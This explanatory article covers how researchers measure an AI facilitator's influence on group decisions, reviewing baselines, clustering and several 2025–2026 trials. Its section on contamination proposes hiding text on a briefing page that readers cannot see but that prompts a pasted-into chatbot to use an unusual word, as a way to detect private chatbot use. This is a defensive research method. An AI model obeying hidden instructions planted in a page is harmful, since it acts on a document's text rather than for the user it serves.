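# Measuring how an AI facilitator steers a group: comparison with no AI, a human facilitator, fixed briefings or random framings

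## What it means to measure an AI's influence on a group

A facilitator runs a group's discussion without having a vote in its decision. Facilitators invite people to speak, ask questions, sum up the discussion and keep time. Citizens' assemblies and companies hire people for this work. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues report in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) that the middle half of 316 American facilitators on one booking site charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now do a version of the job in a live text chat for very little money. In most experiments on this, a handful of strangers make a decision together in an online chat, with a model as facilitator.

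An AI that runs a discussion may also change its outcome. Measuring that change is harder than it sounds because it requires a baseline, the condition with which an experimenter compares the AI-facilitated groups.

### How ordinary facilitation can move a decision

Alsobay and colleagues separate process interventions from content interventions. Process interventions give the discussion structure, such as by keeping time, managing who speaks and pulling contributions together. Content interventions add the facilitator's own judgement, such as a recommendation or a new fact. Designers of AI facilitators often allow only process interventions, but this restriction probably doesn't stop the facilitator from influencing the decision. The boundary between the two types is loose, and *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025), a survey of the field, found no agreed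 taxonomy of what facilitators do. Each of the usual process interventions can also affect the outcome.

An AI facilitator can steer a group through its summaries. In a fast chat, people tend to carry on from the summary rather than the forty messages before it, so whatever it leaves out is lost unless someone raises it again. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority stances, and the models showed order bias. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that summaries changed the sentiment of the source, for example from negative to neutral, in about 22% of cases, and leaned noticeably on the opening of the text in about 6%. They used news interviews and product reviews,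 and older models such as GPT-3.5, so those rates can't be assumed to apply to a current facilitator. Such changes are a concern at any rate of occurrence, because people choose differently when the wording of a problem changes but the options do not, and they give extra weight to what they read first.

Even prompting quiet members to speak can influence a group's decision. Alsobay and colleagues gave groups of five a hidden-profile task, in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds privately. Their AI facilitator addressed somebody directly ("Red, we haven't heard from you...") in 68% of its messages. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups with no facilitator. A new fact can change which option looks best, and so can a new preference. If the silent member disagrees with the others, an invitation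 to speak helps the dissenting side, whether or not the AI has detected the disagreement.

Some systems also propose wording. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, collects written opinions from a group and drafts perhaps 32 candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick a winner, which goes back to the members for criticism. A compromise that no draft contains cannot win that round. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that a perfectly fair count does not help people whom the drafts represent badly. The original system avoided duplicate drafts but had no other mechanism for making them diverse.

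A facilitator can also influence a group through the order of speakers and topics. The facilitator in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a system for teaching ethics through group discussion, gives participants 15 seconds to raise a hand, draws the speaking order at random, and moves to the wrap-up after nine minutes. Drawing the order at random is a sensible precaution because it keeps the AI from regularly putting one side first. A facilitator that chooses the order of topics can have more influence, since the last topic gets only the time that is left.

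Whether an AI facilitator speaks or stays silent depends on how it is configured. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a facilitator that makes this decision each time a participant writes something. A model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's-advocate message that puts forward an alternative when the group seems to be agreeing too early. If the top score is above 70, a second model call writes the message; otherwise the facilitator stays silent. With a threshold of 40, the same model would intervene much more often. Models do seem to intervene too readily. *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) asked ten trained experts and six open models whether short excerpts of discussion called for an intervention, and the models recommended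 intervening far more often than the experts did. A measurement of "the AI's influence" is therefore a measurement of one particular combination of model, prompt and threshold.

### Only one outcome per group

Suppose a city asks panels of residents to split a fixed budget between buses and parks. Each panel discusses the budget in a chat with an AI facilitator and settles on a split. The outcome is the share that goes to buses, which averages 56 per cent across these panels.

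Suppose one of these panels gave buses 60 per cent. To know what the AI contributed, we would also need the split that the same people would have chosen on the same evening without it, which we cannot observe. In the standard framework, set out in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016), every unit has one potential outcome for each treatment it could receive. The causal effect is the comparison between these outcomes, and we can observe at most one of them. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Running the panel again does not solve the problem, because the members have already heard each other's arguments. Asking them what they would have decided without the AI does not solve it either, because they can only guess.

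An experimenter can estimate the AI's average effect across many panels rather than its effect on a single one. Each panel is randomly assigned to the AI or to another arm (an arm is one of the conditions in an experiment). The assignment doesn't depend on how many cyclists or keen gardeners a panel contains, so with enough panels the arms will be alike on average in everything except the facilitation. If panels chose their own arm, those expecting a quarrel might be more likely to choose the AI, and their quarrels would then look like an effect of the AI.

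Published work does not always meet this standard. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran 144 groups with facilitators that followed hand-written expert prompts. They then recruited 154 new groups for a facilitator that had learned its own rules, and compared the two sets. The tasks, platform and underlying model stayed the same, but the two sets came from separate rounds of recruitment, so a difference in who signed up could be mistaken for an effect of the new rules.

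### The formula

With random assignment in place, the calculation is a subtraction. For a baseline b:

influence relative to b = (average outcome with the AI) − (average outcome under b)

Each average uses one number per group. For the panels, the result is 56 minus the average share for buses under b, in percentage points. A positive result means that the AI-facilitated panels gave more to buses, on average, than the baseline panels did. Without the baseline average, we can't tell whether 56 is high or low.

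Influence is any difference between the outcome with the AI and the outcome under a stated baseline. Steering is influence that moves the decision towards a particular option. Neither word implies intent or harm. Córdova and colleagues gave groups of three a hidden-profile hiring task with one best candidate. In each of their two AI arms, 26 of 46 groups chose that candidate unanimously, compared with 15 of 46 groups without facilitation, a difference of about 24 percentage points. The AI had no access to the candidates' ratings and could not have identified the best one. The effect still counts as steering because it moved groups towards a particular option, and the shift was desirable because that option was the best candidate. A shift on the bus-and-park question could not be justified this way, because that question has no correct answer.

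An AI facilitator's measured influence depends on the baseline. A trial by Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned 281 groups to four arms: no facilitator, a one-time message asking everyone to share what they knew, a human facilitator, and an AI facilitator. The main outcome was the number of distinct facts that a group brought up. On average, AI-facilitated groups brought up 2.9 more facts than groups with no facilitator, 2.47 more than groups with a human facilitator, and 1.58 more than groups that saw the message. These three estimates differ only because their baselines differ, since they all use the same average for the AI groups. For example, subtracting the third estimate from the first gives 2.9 − 1.58 = 1.32, which is how many more facts the groups that saw the message brought up than the groups with no facilitator. Two people who agree on everything an AI did may therefore disagree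 about how strongly it influenced a group because they have different baselines in mind.

If the AI pushed half the panels ten points towards buses and the other half ten points towards parks, the formula would return zero because the average would not move. It is therefore worth checking the spread of outcomes in each arm before concluding that the AI moved no panel.

### Why the group is the unit

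An experiment on an AI facilitator should count groups rather than people, even though there are more people. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) gives two common reasons for assigning whole clusters of people to a treatment, and both apply here. The first is practical, since an AI that posts in a shared chat cannot facilitate for Anna and not for Ben. The second is interference, which means that one person's treatment may affect another person's outcome. Private messages would not prevent interference. If the AI privately nudges Anna and she then persuades Ben, his answer changes too.

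*Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (Fu, Samii and Wang, 2026) analyzes experiments in which people's outcomes depend on who else is in their group. Its smallest example has four people in two groups of two, one of which is treated. Each person can be in the treated group with any of three partners, and so has three potential outcomes under treatment instead of the usual one. The average effect is then an average over possible groupings as well as over people. An effect estimated on randomly formed panels of strangers therefore applies to panels of that kind, and may not hold for a council committee that has met for ten years.

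Interference also affects the margin of error. Fu and colleagues show that standard errors clustered by group, which allow for similarity among a group's members, remain valid under interference, while the usual individual-level ones do not. If all five members of each of 40 panels report the same final split, the 200 answers provide only 40 independent pieces of information. Treating the answers as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and many null results would wrongly appear statistically significant. Athey and Imbens recommend making the group-level analysis the primary one. Alsobay and colleagues did this even for their survey questions, averaging the answers within each group before comparing arms.

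### The decision, the discussion and the experience

The formula works for any outcome that yields a number per group, and trials of AI facilitation collect several. One is the group's decision, such as which candidate or city it chose or what share it allotted to buses. Others measure the quality of the discussion, such as how many private facts came out, whether everyone spoke and whether people gave reasons. Surveys measure how participants felt, including whether they felt heard, found the session productive and liked the facilitator.

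One of these often changes without the others. In the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, the AI brought out more facts, but neither the final choices nor the participants' attitudes to the task and the group changed significantly. Córdova and colleagues tested an AI that wrote to the whole group and another that wrote to each member privately. Both arms reached the same accuracy, but participants rated the shared facilitator significantly higher on seven of eight questions. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a facilitator may get a result from a group whose members barely had a chance to speak, or run a pleasant session that produces no result. Steering can be detected only in the group's decision, not in satisfaction scores or a tally of who spoke.

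A trial that reports only agreement has not tested for steering, because an agreement score measures how close members' answers are to each other, whatever those answers are. Three panellists who all give buses 40 per cent of the budget get the same score as three who all give them 70 per cent. A facilitator could shift the decision in this way because a group that wants to finish needs a number to settle on, and the latest summary contains one. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a charity-allocation trial, where some charities' shares shifted by up to 5.5 percentage points but agreement did not change significantly.

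### Four baselines

The second term of the formula remains open. Experimenters can fill it in four main ways, and each answers a different question.

- Groups with no AI discuss the same matter on their own. This comparison tells a city whether adding the AI changes what its panels would otherwise decide. Córdova and colleagues chose it because most groups never have a facilitator of any sort.
- Groups with a human facilitator get the same kind of help from a person. Here the question is whether it makes a difference to the decision that an AI does the job.
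- Groups with fixed briefing materials all work from the same prepared text, much as organisers of deliberative polls hand out balanced briefings before people talk. The comparison asks whether the AI takes a group somewhere that the shared information alone would not have taken it.
- Groups with a random framing receive one drawn by lot from a framing pool. A framing is the way a question is put: which aspects come first, which considerations it names, and in what words. The question is whether the AI's own way of putting things moves the decision away from where an arbitrary draw from the pool would leave it on average.

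## Comparing with groups that have no AI

Two trials published in 2026 compared AI-facilitated groups with groups that had no facilitator. One asked groups a question of values and the other gave them a task with a right answer, so their results can show quite different things.

### The charity-allocation trial

Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 879 participants, in groups of three, to divide real donations worth $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members split a budget privately, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then each made a final private split. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more weight in the payout, so people had a reason to converge as well as to care where the money went.

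Study 1 compared three models as facilitators (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) in 68 groups, with the same one-sentence prompt for each. Study 2 used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with having no facilitator, in 225 groups. Every group had one round under each of these three conditions, in random order. One facilitator mainly summarised. The other, which the researchers called principles-based, watched for six listed problems, such as uneven participation or quick agreement without reasons, and spoke when it detected one. The researchers prompted both to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

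The main outcome was how much agreement rose during the discussion, on a 0-to-100 scale adapted from Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of how closely several people's ratings match. In Study 2, agreement rose by an average of 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the principles-based facilitator. These differences were not statistically significant.

But there was little room for improvement. Parisi and colleagues give a median score of 91.1 after the first round's discussion, with the middle half of groups between 68.3 and 100. In their appendix tables, the unfacilitated groups have a higher median for that round, 98.2. The two figures don't match, but by either one, most groups finished near the top of the scale. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that facilitators can't help people agree.

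Compared with rounds without a facilitator, the Global Fund for Women's share after discussion was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33% that each charity would get in an even three-way split. The charity still ended up with $838 of the $7,200, slightly more than an equal one-ninth share.

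Participants in Study 2 preferred having an AI facilitator to having none, and many who chose one of the AI facilitators said it had made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't support this. Members' turns were about as unequal with an AI facilitator as without one, and the three members together wrote 14 messages per round instead of 15. Ratings of feeling heard were also nearly the same, at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either AI.

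### How well the steering claim holds up

Parisi and colleagues label the steering analysis exploratory, and they chose their sample size to detect changes in agreement rather than in allocations. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, so about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Both shifts for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, which is also below the threshold of about 0.003 (0.05/18) set by a strict correction for 18 comparisons.

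A more serious concern is that the test may have counted people instead of groups. Each group saw each charity once, so about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women under each condition. This concern doesn't affect the p-values if the researchers ran Welch's t-test on group averages. But if they ran it on the 225 members' separate allocations, the standard error could be too small by a factor of up to √3. At that maximum, a p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.06. Reanalysing the data with one number per group would settle this.

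The trial's other steering result is weaker. Parisi and colleagues report that the Gemini facilitator in Study 1 raised the share of the International Fund for Animal Welfare relative to an "all-human baseline". But Study 1 had no such baseline, because an AI facilitated every round. Only Study 2 had unfacilitated rounds, so the baseline must have come from there. The two studies recruited separately, and women made up 49% of the first sample and 57% of the second. The samples may also have differed in how much they cared about animals, which could explain the shift.

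Parisi and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Facilitators often restated the splits that members had suggested, which may have given an unusual proposal more prominence and legitimacy. In one Gemini-facilitated group, one member proposed 40/40/20 and another had put everything on two animal charities. The facilitator asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50/50/0, and all three members accepted within about half a minute. But one member had already offered to move to 50/50, so the group might well have agreed on that split without the facilitator.

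The evidence for the mechanism comes from reading transcripts and counting frequent phrases. An outlier can be high or low, so restating outliers doesn't explain why this charity lost money under both facilitators. The mechanism also doesn't explain why the principles-based facilitator produced the larger shift, since Parisi and colleagues observed the restating particularly in the summariser. An experimenter could test the idea by randomly assigning groups to a facilitator that is allowed to repeat members' numbers or to one that isn't.

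The trial also had no human facilitator. A person summarizing the same chats might have repeated the same proposals. The results support the claim that adding this AI to a five-minute discussion probably changed at least one charity's share, but they don't show that the change was specific to AI.

### When the task has a right answer

The hiring trial by Córdova and colleagues can show whether the AI's influence was good, because it defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Its 138 groups chose among three candidates for a faculty job, each described by ten attributes. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that nobody else did.

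The researchers arranged the ratings so that each member started with a different favourite. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see before the discussion.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A is the right choice, but no single member has enough evidence to show it. Member 3 has to mention that A is exceptional in collaborations, and Member 1 has to mention A's mentorship and teaching. If the group discusses only the four attributes that everyone can see, C looks best.

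Both forms of AI facilitation raised the share of groups that chose A unanimously from 32.6% to 56.5%. For each AI arm, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large.

When a task has a known correct answer, experimenters can tell whether the AI helped or harmed the group. If the AI's devil's-advocate messages had talked groups out of the right candidate, accuracy would have fallen. The charity trial had no such answer. A lower share for the Global Fund for Women is an improvement if unaided groups were giving it too much and a loss if they weren't, and the experiment can't show which, however large the shift. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their kind of facilitator helps when there is no correct answer.

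Even in the hiring task, a facilitator could raise the number of correct groups by making them more united as well as better informed, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A. Groups with an AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they wrote about 60% more messages of agreement. Among groups where no member had enough information by the end of the discussion to identify A as the best, 6 of 11 with an AI still chose A unanimously, compared with 1 of 8 without. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some of the gain came from agreement. Counting how many groups united behind B or C would show how much of the gain did.

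The AI also had information that a facilitator would rarely have in a real meeting. The shared facilitator's prompt left out the ratings but listed which member had information on which attributes, so the AI could, for example, invite Member 1 to speak about teaching. The comparison with unaided groups therefore measures the combined effect of facilitation and this information. Adding a condition in which groups received the list but no AI would separate the two effects.

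### Different versions of "no AI"

Removing the AI can also remove a whole activity. If one arm spends seven minutes thinking carefully with a chatbot and the other doesn't, any difference might come from the time spent thinking rather than the chatbot. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* by using two arms without AI. Their AI talked to people individually before the group met and did not facilitate the discussion, but the same design can be used to study facilitation.

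The trial had 1,173 participants in 391 groups of three, with each group discussing one of three American policy questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. All participants read a short neutral primer. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others spent the time alone, writing answers to the same prompts. The rest watched an unrelated video to keep the delay before the discussion the same.

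The outcome was discussion quality, scored on a standard index that includes how well people justify their views and how they treat counterarguments. Groups that had reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than groups that had written alone. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement over the video, so the benefit seems to come from the AI's questioning rather than from time spent thinking. The comparison with the video could not show this on its own, because it would have given the same result if writing alone had worked as well as the AI.

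One weakness in the scoring is that Gemma 4, the model that graded the discussions, also powered the chatbot. If people picked up phrasing from the chatbot that Gemma 4 tends to score highly, their scores would rise without any real improvement. Li and colleagues checked the grades against a second model and human judgement on a sample of 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

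Their opinion data show why a no-AI arm is needed. Between the start and end of the experiment, participants in all three arms moved against live facial recognition, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Researchers who had only before-and-after data from the AI groups would have attributed the whole shift to the AI.

The result also depends on when opinions are measured. Right after the reflection stage, people who had used the AI had moved by an average of 0.42 points in either direction, compared with 0.30 for those who wrote alone and 0.24 for those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, the total changes were 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 respectively. The AI therefore appeared to have an effect only when opinions were measured before the discussion.

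Writing alone, without AI, left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, and with less confidence that they understood the policy. An experimenter who used solitary writing as the only baseline could not have detected this, and might have concluded that the AI moderated people's views when writing had made the comparison group's views more extreme.

In a Finnish experiment from 2026, even the groups without AI had a human facilitator. Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*, report on 470 students at the University of Turku who met on Zoom in April in 86 small groups, each led by a trained facilitator. Each group had about two hours to write three recommendations on how the university should regulate the use of AI in studies. The students questioned experts in the first half and drafted their recommendations together in the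 second.

Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, describe a two-by-two design in which groups had no AI, AI only while learning, AI only while bringing their viewpoints together, or AI at both stages. The effect of AI in the learning stage is the average of two differences, one among groups without AI at the later stage and one among groups with it. The effect at the later stage can be calculated the same way, so every group contributes to both estimates. If the organisers divided the 86 groups evenly, each estimate compares about 43 groups with 43 others, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.6 standard deviations in a group-level outcome. The study could easily miss a much smaller effect.

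Kulha and colleagues leave the effects of the language model for later publications. They report average ratings for all participants together, such as 9.4 out of 10 for the facilitator's impartiality and 8.4 for the fairness of the drafting process. High averages across all four arms are compatible with any amount of steering. The 258 recommendations would be more informative, because coders who did not know which groups had used AI could rate how permissive each one was, and researchers could then compare the arms. Such a test would be particularly interesting here because the AI was helping students write rules about AI.

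When those results appear, they will show what AI adds to a discussion that already has a facilitator and access to experts. A city that runs unsupervised online chats could not assume the same effect, because a human facilitator may already do much of what the AI would do, or may correct its mistakes.

### Is unaided discussion neutral?

Research gives little support for the idea that groups left to themselves are neutral, which we assume if we treat the difference from a no-AI arm as the AI's interference. People spend more time discussing facts they all know than facts only one of them knows, a pattern called the common-knowledge effect. A few members often do most of the talking, and groups tend to settle on an early favourite before weighing the alternatives.

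The unaided groups in the hiring trial showed the first of these. On average, they brought up only 1.7 of the six privately held ratings of the best candidate, A. In 28 of the 46 groups, at most one member finished the discussion with enough information to identify A as the best. Even among the 15 groups in which all three members had enough information, only nine voted unanimously for A.

Unequal speaking was less of a problem in that trial, where members' shares of the words were fairly even in all three arms, perhaps because three strangers with a bonus at stake have few reasons to stay quiet. The principles-based facilitator in the charity trial flagged premature or unsupported agreement 636 times, more than any other problem on its list, and uneven participation 277 times. Those counts are the model's own diagnoses, and models tend to flag a need for intervention more often than trained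 facilitators do. Unaided groups do have biases, but the size of those biases depends on the task and the people, so an experimenter should measure them in the no-AI arm rather than assume them.

A group's range of views may also be narrow before the discussion starts. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) attributes this to people choosing which discussions to join and to platforms that mostly connect like-minded people. In its two randomised experiments, a bot looked for missing arguments and added them to the chat, and the range of arguments grew. Comparing such a bot's groups with unaided ones clearly shows that it has influence. The comparison can't show whether the bot distorts the discussion or repairs it, because that depends on whether the missing arguments deserved a hearing.

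The same difficulty arises with buses and parks. Suppose commuters talk most in the unaided panels, and those panels favour buses as a result. An AI that draws out the quieter members would move the split towards parks. The formula would measure that shift accurately, but the city still wouldn't know whether the AI had introduced a bias or removed one.

Both teams give practical reasons for this baseline. Most groups meet without a facilitator, and Córdova and colleagues expect cheap AI to have its largest effect in those groups. Parisi and colleagues point out that nobody hires a professional facilitator for a five-minute stand-up meeting or a quick committee vote. They add that human facilitators differ from one another, which would make the models and strategies harder to compare.

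Groups with no AI are a relevant baseline for a team that would otherwise have met alone, because the difference between aided and unaided groups is what the AI will change. The team has reason to care about that difference even if its old habits weren't neutral. This argument doesn't apply to a citizens' assembly, which would have hired a human facilitator anyway. It also gives no reason to regard the unaided decision as correct.

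### When AI gets into the no-AI arm

Participants in the no-AI arm may use AI on their own. Córdova and colleagues note that people increasingly take their own AI assistants to meetings, and someone in an online experiment can consult a chatbot in another browser tab without anyone noticing. This contaminates the comparison, because groups in the no-AI arm then receive some of the treatment.

A little private chatbot use can affect many groups, because one member can bring a chatbot's argument into the chat. If each participant independently has a 10% chance of consulting one, about 27% of groups of three (1 − 0.9³) and 41% of groups of five will contain at least one user.

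To see the effect on the estimate, suppose that panels with no AI whatsoever would give buses 48% of the budget. The AI-facilitated panels give 56%, so the facilitator's influence is 8 points. Now suppose that a quarter of the no-AI panels include someone who consults a chatbot, and that this moves those panels by the same 8 points. The no-AI average rises to 50%, and the measured influence falls to 6. In general, if only the no-AI arm is contaminated:

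measured influence = true influence − (share of no-AI groups contaminated × effect of the private chatbot)

Contamination can also make the facilitator's influence look too large. This happens if the private chatbots favour parks, because the last term is then negative. If people consult chatbots equally often in both arms, the experiment estimates what a facilitator changes among people who already use AI. That may be the more realistic question, but "no AI" suggests a comparison with people who don't use AI at all.

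The design of Study 2 of the charity trial may have contaminated the comparison. Each group had one round without a facilitator, and the order was random, so in about two-thirds of groups an AI had already facilitated at least one earlier round. Those groups may have kept doing some of the things the AI had done, such as asking everyone for an exact split. First rounds avoid this problem. In those rounds, agreement rose by 10.4 points with the summariser and 7.1 without a facilitator, a wider gap than the one across all rounds. But the summariser's groups started 2.6 points lower and finished only 0.7 points higher, so this is weak evidence that carry-over concealed a benefit. The same first-round comparison would be worth making for the Global Fund for Women.

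Private chatbot use is hard to recognise from the text alone. In one transcript from Study 1, 53 seconds after the chat opened, a participant posted a polished argument of nearly a hundred words. Messages in that trial averaged about ten words. The same person's next message was "Guy how about this", and the group adopted the 40/30/30 split proposed in the long message. That message may have come from a chatbot, or from notes the participant made during the private allocation a moment earlier.

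An experimenter can collect better evidence of chatbot use while the trial runs. With participants' consent, the chat platform can record when someone pastes text or leaves the window. The exit survey can include a question about chatbot use, with a promise that the answer won't affect payment. The briefing page can contain text that is invisible to readers but prompts a chatbot to use an unusual word if someone pastes in the whole page. None of these methods detects a person who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and retypes it, so the count is a minimum. Using fictional candidates or charities also helps, because a chatbot has no information about them beyond what the participant types in.

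Removing the contaminated groups from the no-AI arm is usually a mistake, because people who turn to a chatbot may be less confident or care more about the outcome, and without their groups the two arms would no longer be alike on average. It is safer to keep every group in its assigned arm, report the rate of private use in each arm, and show how far the estimate would move under different assumptions. In the bus example, dividing 6 by the uncontaminated share of 0.75 recovers the true 8 points, but only because the example assumes a private chatbot moves a panel exactly as far as the facilitator does.

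## Comparing with a human facilitator

A citizens' assembly that would hire a facilitator anyway needs to know what changes if an AI does the job instead. The baseline is groups with a human facilitator who has, as far as possible, the same instructions, powers and time as the AI.

The result can differ a lot from a comparison with unaided groups. In the bus example, panels gave buses 48% on their own and 56% with an AI. If panels with a human facilitator give 54%, the AI's influence is 8 points relative to no facilitator but only 2 points relative to a person. The two results are connected:

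influence relative to no facilitator = influence relative to a human + (average with a human − average with no facilitator)

In the example, the AI moved panels 8 points from where they would have gone alone, 2 points more than human facilitators did. The other 6 points are the influence that comes with the role when a person fills it. A comparison with human facilitators leaves out these 6 points and so assumes that this influence is acceptable. If the human-facilitated panels had also given buses 56%, the AI's influence would be zero by this baseline, even though it would still have moved panels 8 points.

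Averaging across panels can also hide the influence of individual human facilitators. If half of them push their panels six points towards buses and the other half push six points towards parks, the effects cancel out in the average. An AI that pushes every panel three points towards buses has a measured influence of three points, even though it moves each panel less than a person would. A city that runs one panel might therefore prefer the AI, but a government that runs a thousand panels with the same model might not, because the AI would push them all in the same direction.

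### A trial with four arms

The trial by Alsobay and colleagues, released in August 2025, gave a human facilitator and an AI the same task and the same instructions. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Ten facts described each city. If a favourable fact counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and an unfavourable one as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that every member saw Myloria as the best choice, with 3 points against 1 or 2 for Eldoron.

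Seventy groups had no help. Another 71 saw the one-time message about sharing information. These groups were an active control, because they received part of what a facilitator provides but no AI. In 70 groups a sixth participant acted as facilitator, and in the last 70 GPT-4o did. Both kinds of facilitator were told to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons, and neither saw the facts about the cities. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

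The table compares the AI groups, 23% of which chose Eldoron, with each of the other arms. The intervals are approximate and are calculated from the published percentages and group numbers.

| Baseline | Distinct facts mentioned: AI minus baseline | Baseline groups that chose the best city | Best city chosen: AI minus baseline | 95% interval for that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | +2.90 | 31% | −8 points | −23 to +6 |
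| One-time message | +1.58 | 21% | +2 points | −12 to +15 |
| Human facilitator | +2.47 | 30% | −7 points | −22 to +7 |

The AI brought out more facts than any of the alternatives. The researchers had registered in advance that these tests would be one-sided. The evidence was weakest for the comparison with the message, where the p-value was 0.02, or about 0.04 in a two-sided test. Groups with human facilitators brought out only 0.43 more facts than groups working alone, a difference well within what chance could produce. For this outcome, comparing the AI with a human facilitator therefore gives nearly the same result as comparing it with no facilitator.

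AI-facilitated groups picked the best city as their final choice less often than unaided or human-facilitated groups, and slightly more often than groups that saw the message, so the sign of the AI's estimated effect depends on the baseline. These differences could be due to chance, because every interval includes zero and a test across all four arms gives a p-value of 0.42.

The intervals are wide, though. Relative to a human facilitator, the AI could have lowered the share of groups choosing Eldoron by as much as 22 points or raised it by as much as 7. Alsobay and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of two facts. With 70 groups per arm, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in choices only if the true difference was at least about 22 points. The AI could therefore have steered groups considerably without producing a significant difference. The share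 choosing Eldoron also wouldn't change if an AI moved groups from Myloria to Cragnio, so a proper test for steering would compare how each arm's choices were split among all three cities.

Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen if it had simply added up the facts it mentioned. Eldoron would have won in 63% of the AI groups and 47% of the human-facilitated ones, compared with 60% of unaided groups and 48% of those that saw the message. So the AI was 16 points ahead of the human facilitators on the information groups mentioned, but 7 points behind on what groups did with it. In a statistical model of groups' choices between Eldoron and Myloria, a point for Myloria counted 86% more than a point for Eldoron, probably because every member started out preferring Myloria.

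A newer AI might do better. Córdova and colleagues found that a facilitator running on GPT-5 raised the share of correct choices in a hidden-profile task. But they didn't test a human facilitator, and they say explicitly that they were not asking whether an AI can replace one. If a person sending the same summaries and nudges had produced the same gain, the AI's influence relative to that person would be zero.

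### What the human arm did differently

The human and AI facilitators in the four-arm trial had the same instructions, but the AI wrote much more. In ten minutes, the human facilitators sent an average of nine messages of about nine words each, or roughly 80 words in total, while GPT-4o sent seven messages of about 79 words each, or roughly 550 words. Only a quarter of the human facilitators' messages addressed a particular member, and 23% of these facilitators never addressed anyone individually, whereas the AI did so in every group. Participants rated the AI as better at drawing out and pulling together information, but also as more distracting.

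An organiser choosing between this AI and an untrained volunteer can use the comparison as it is, since speed is part of what the AI offers. The comparison is less useful for explaining why the two differ. An experimenter could test whether the AI's judgement matters, apart from its typing speed, by capping the length of its messages or giving the human facilitators ready-made prompts to send.

The human arm also lost more groups. The researchers dropped any group in which a participant wrote nothing or failed to finish, which removed 15 groups from the human arm and seven from each of the others. Groups in the human arm had six people instead of five, but at the other arms' dropout rate, the extra person would account for only one or two of the eight extra losses. If the other extra losses were groups whose facilitators stayed silent or left, excluding those groups made randomly chosen volunteers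 look like better facilitators than they are.

Participants knew which kind of facilitator they had, so their beliefs about AI are part of the measured difference. Those beliefs can put the AI at a disadvantage before the discussion starts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) used a survey experiment in Germany to study how AI affects people's willingness to take part, and they call the drop in willingness an "AI penalty". In the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, many participants who had worked with an AI facilitator were open to either kind next time, while those who had worked with a person were noticeably less willing to try an AI.

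Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, took more care to make the arms feel alike. Their participants played a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with a human mediator, an AI mediator or none. Because finding a human mediator takes time, the researchers also made sellers wait for an AI mediator, about five minutes on average. They told participants only in the debriefing which of the other parties had been AI. The AI mediators were significantly better than the human ones at reducing negative emotion, and they proposed more trade-offs. Proposing a trade-off can steer people towards a particular deal, but the researchers could check whether the deals were good because each seller had stated beforehand how much each issue mattered.

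### The Habermas Machine against human mediators

The best-known comparison between AI and human mediators is an older study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which tested the Habermas Machine on British participants in 2023. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but the design and reasoning are still worth studying. The machine only drafts group statements from the opinions that participants write, and does not run a conversation.

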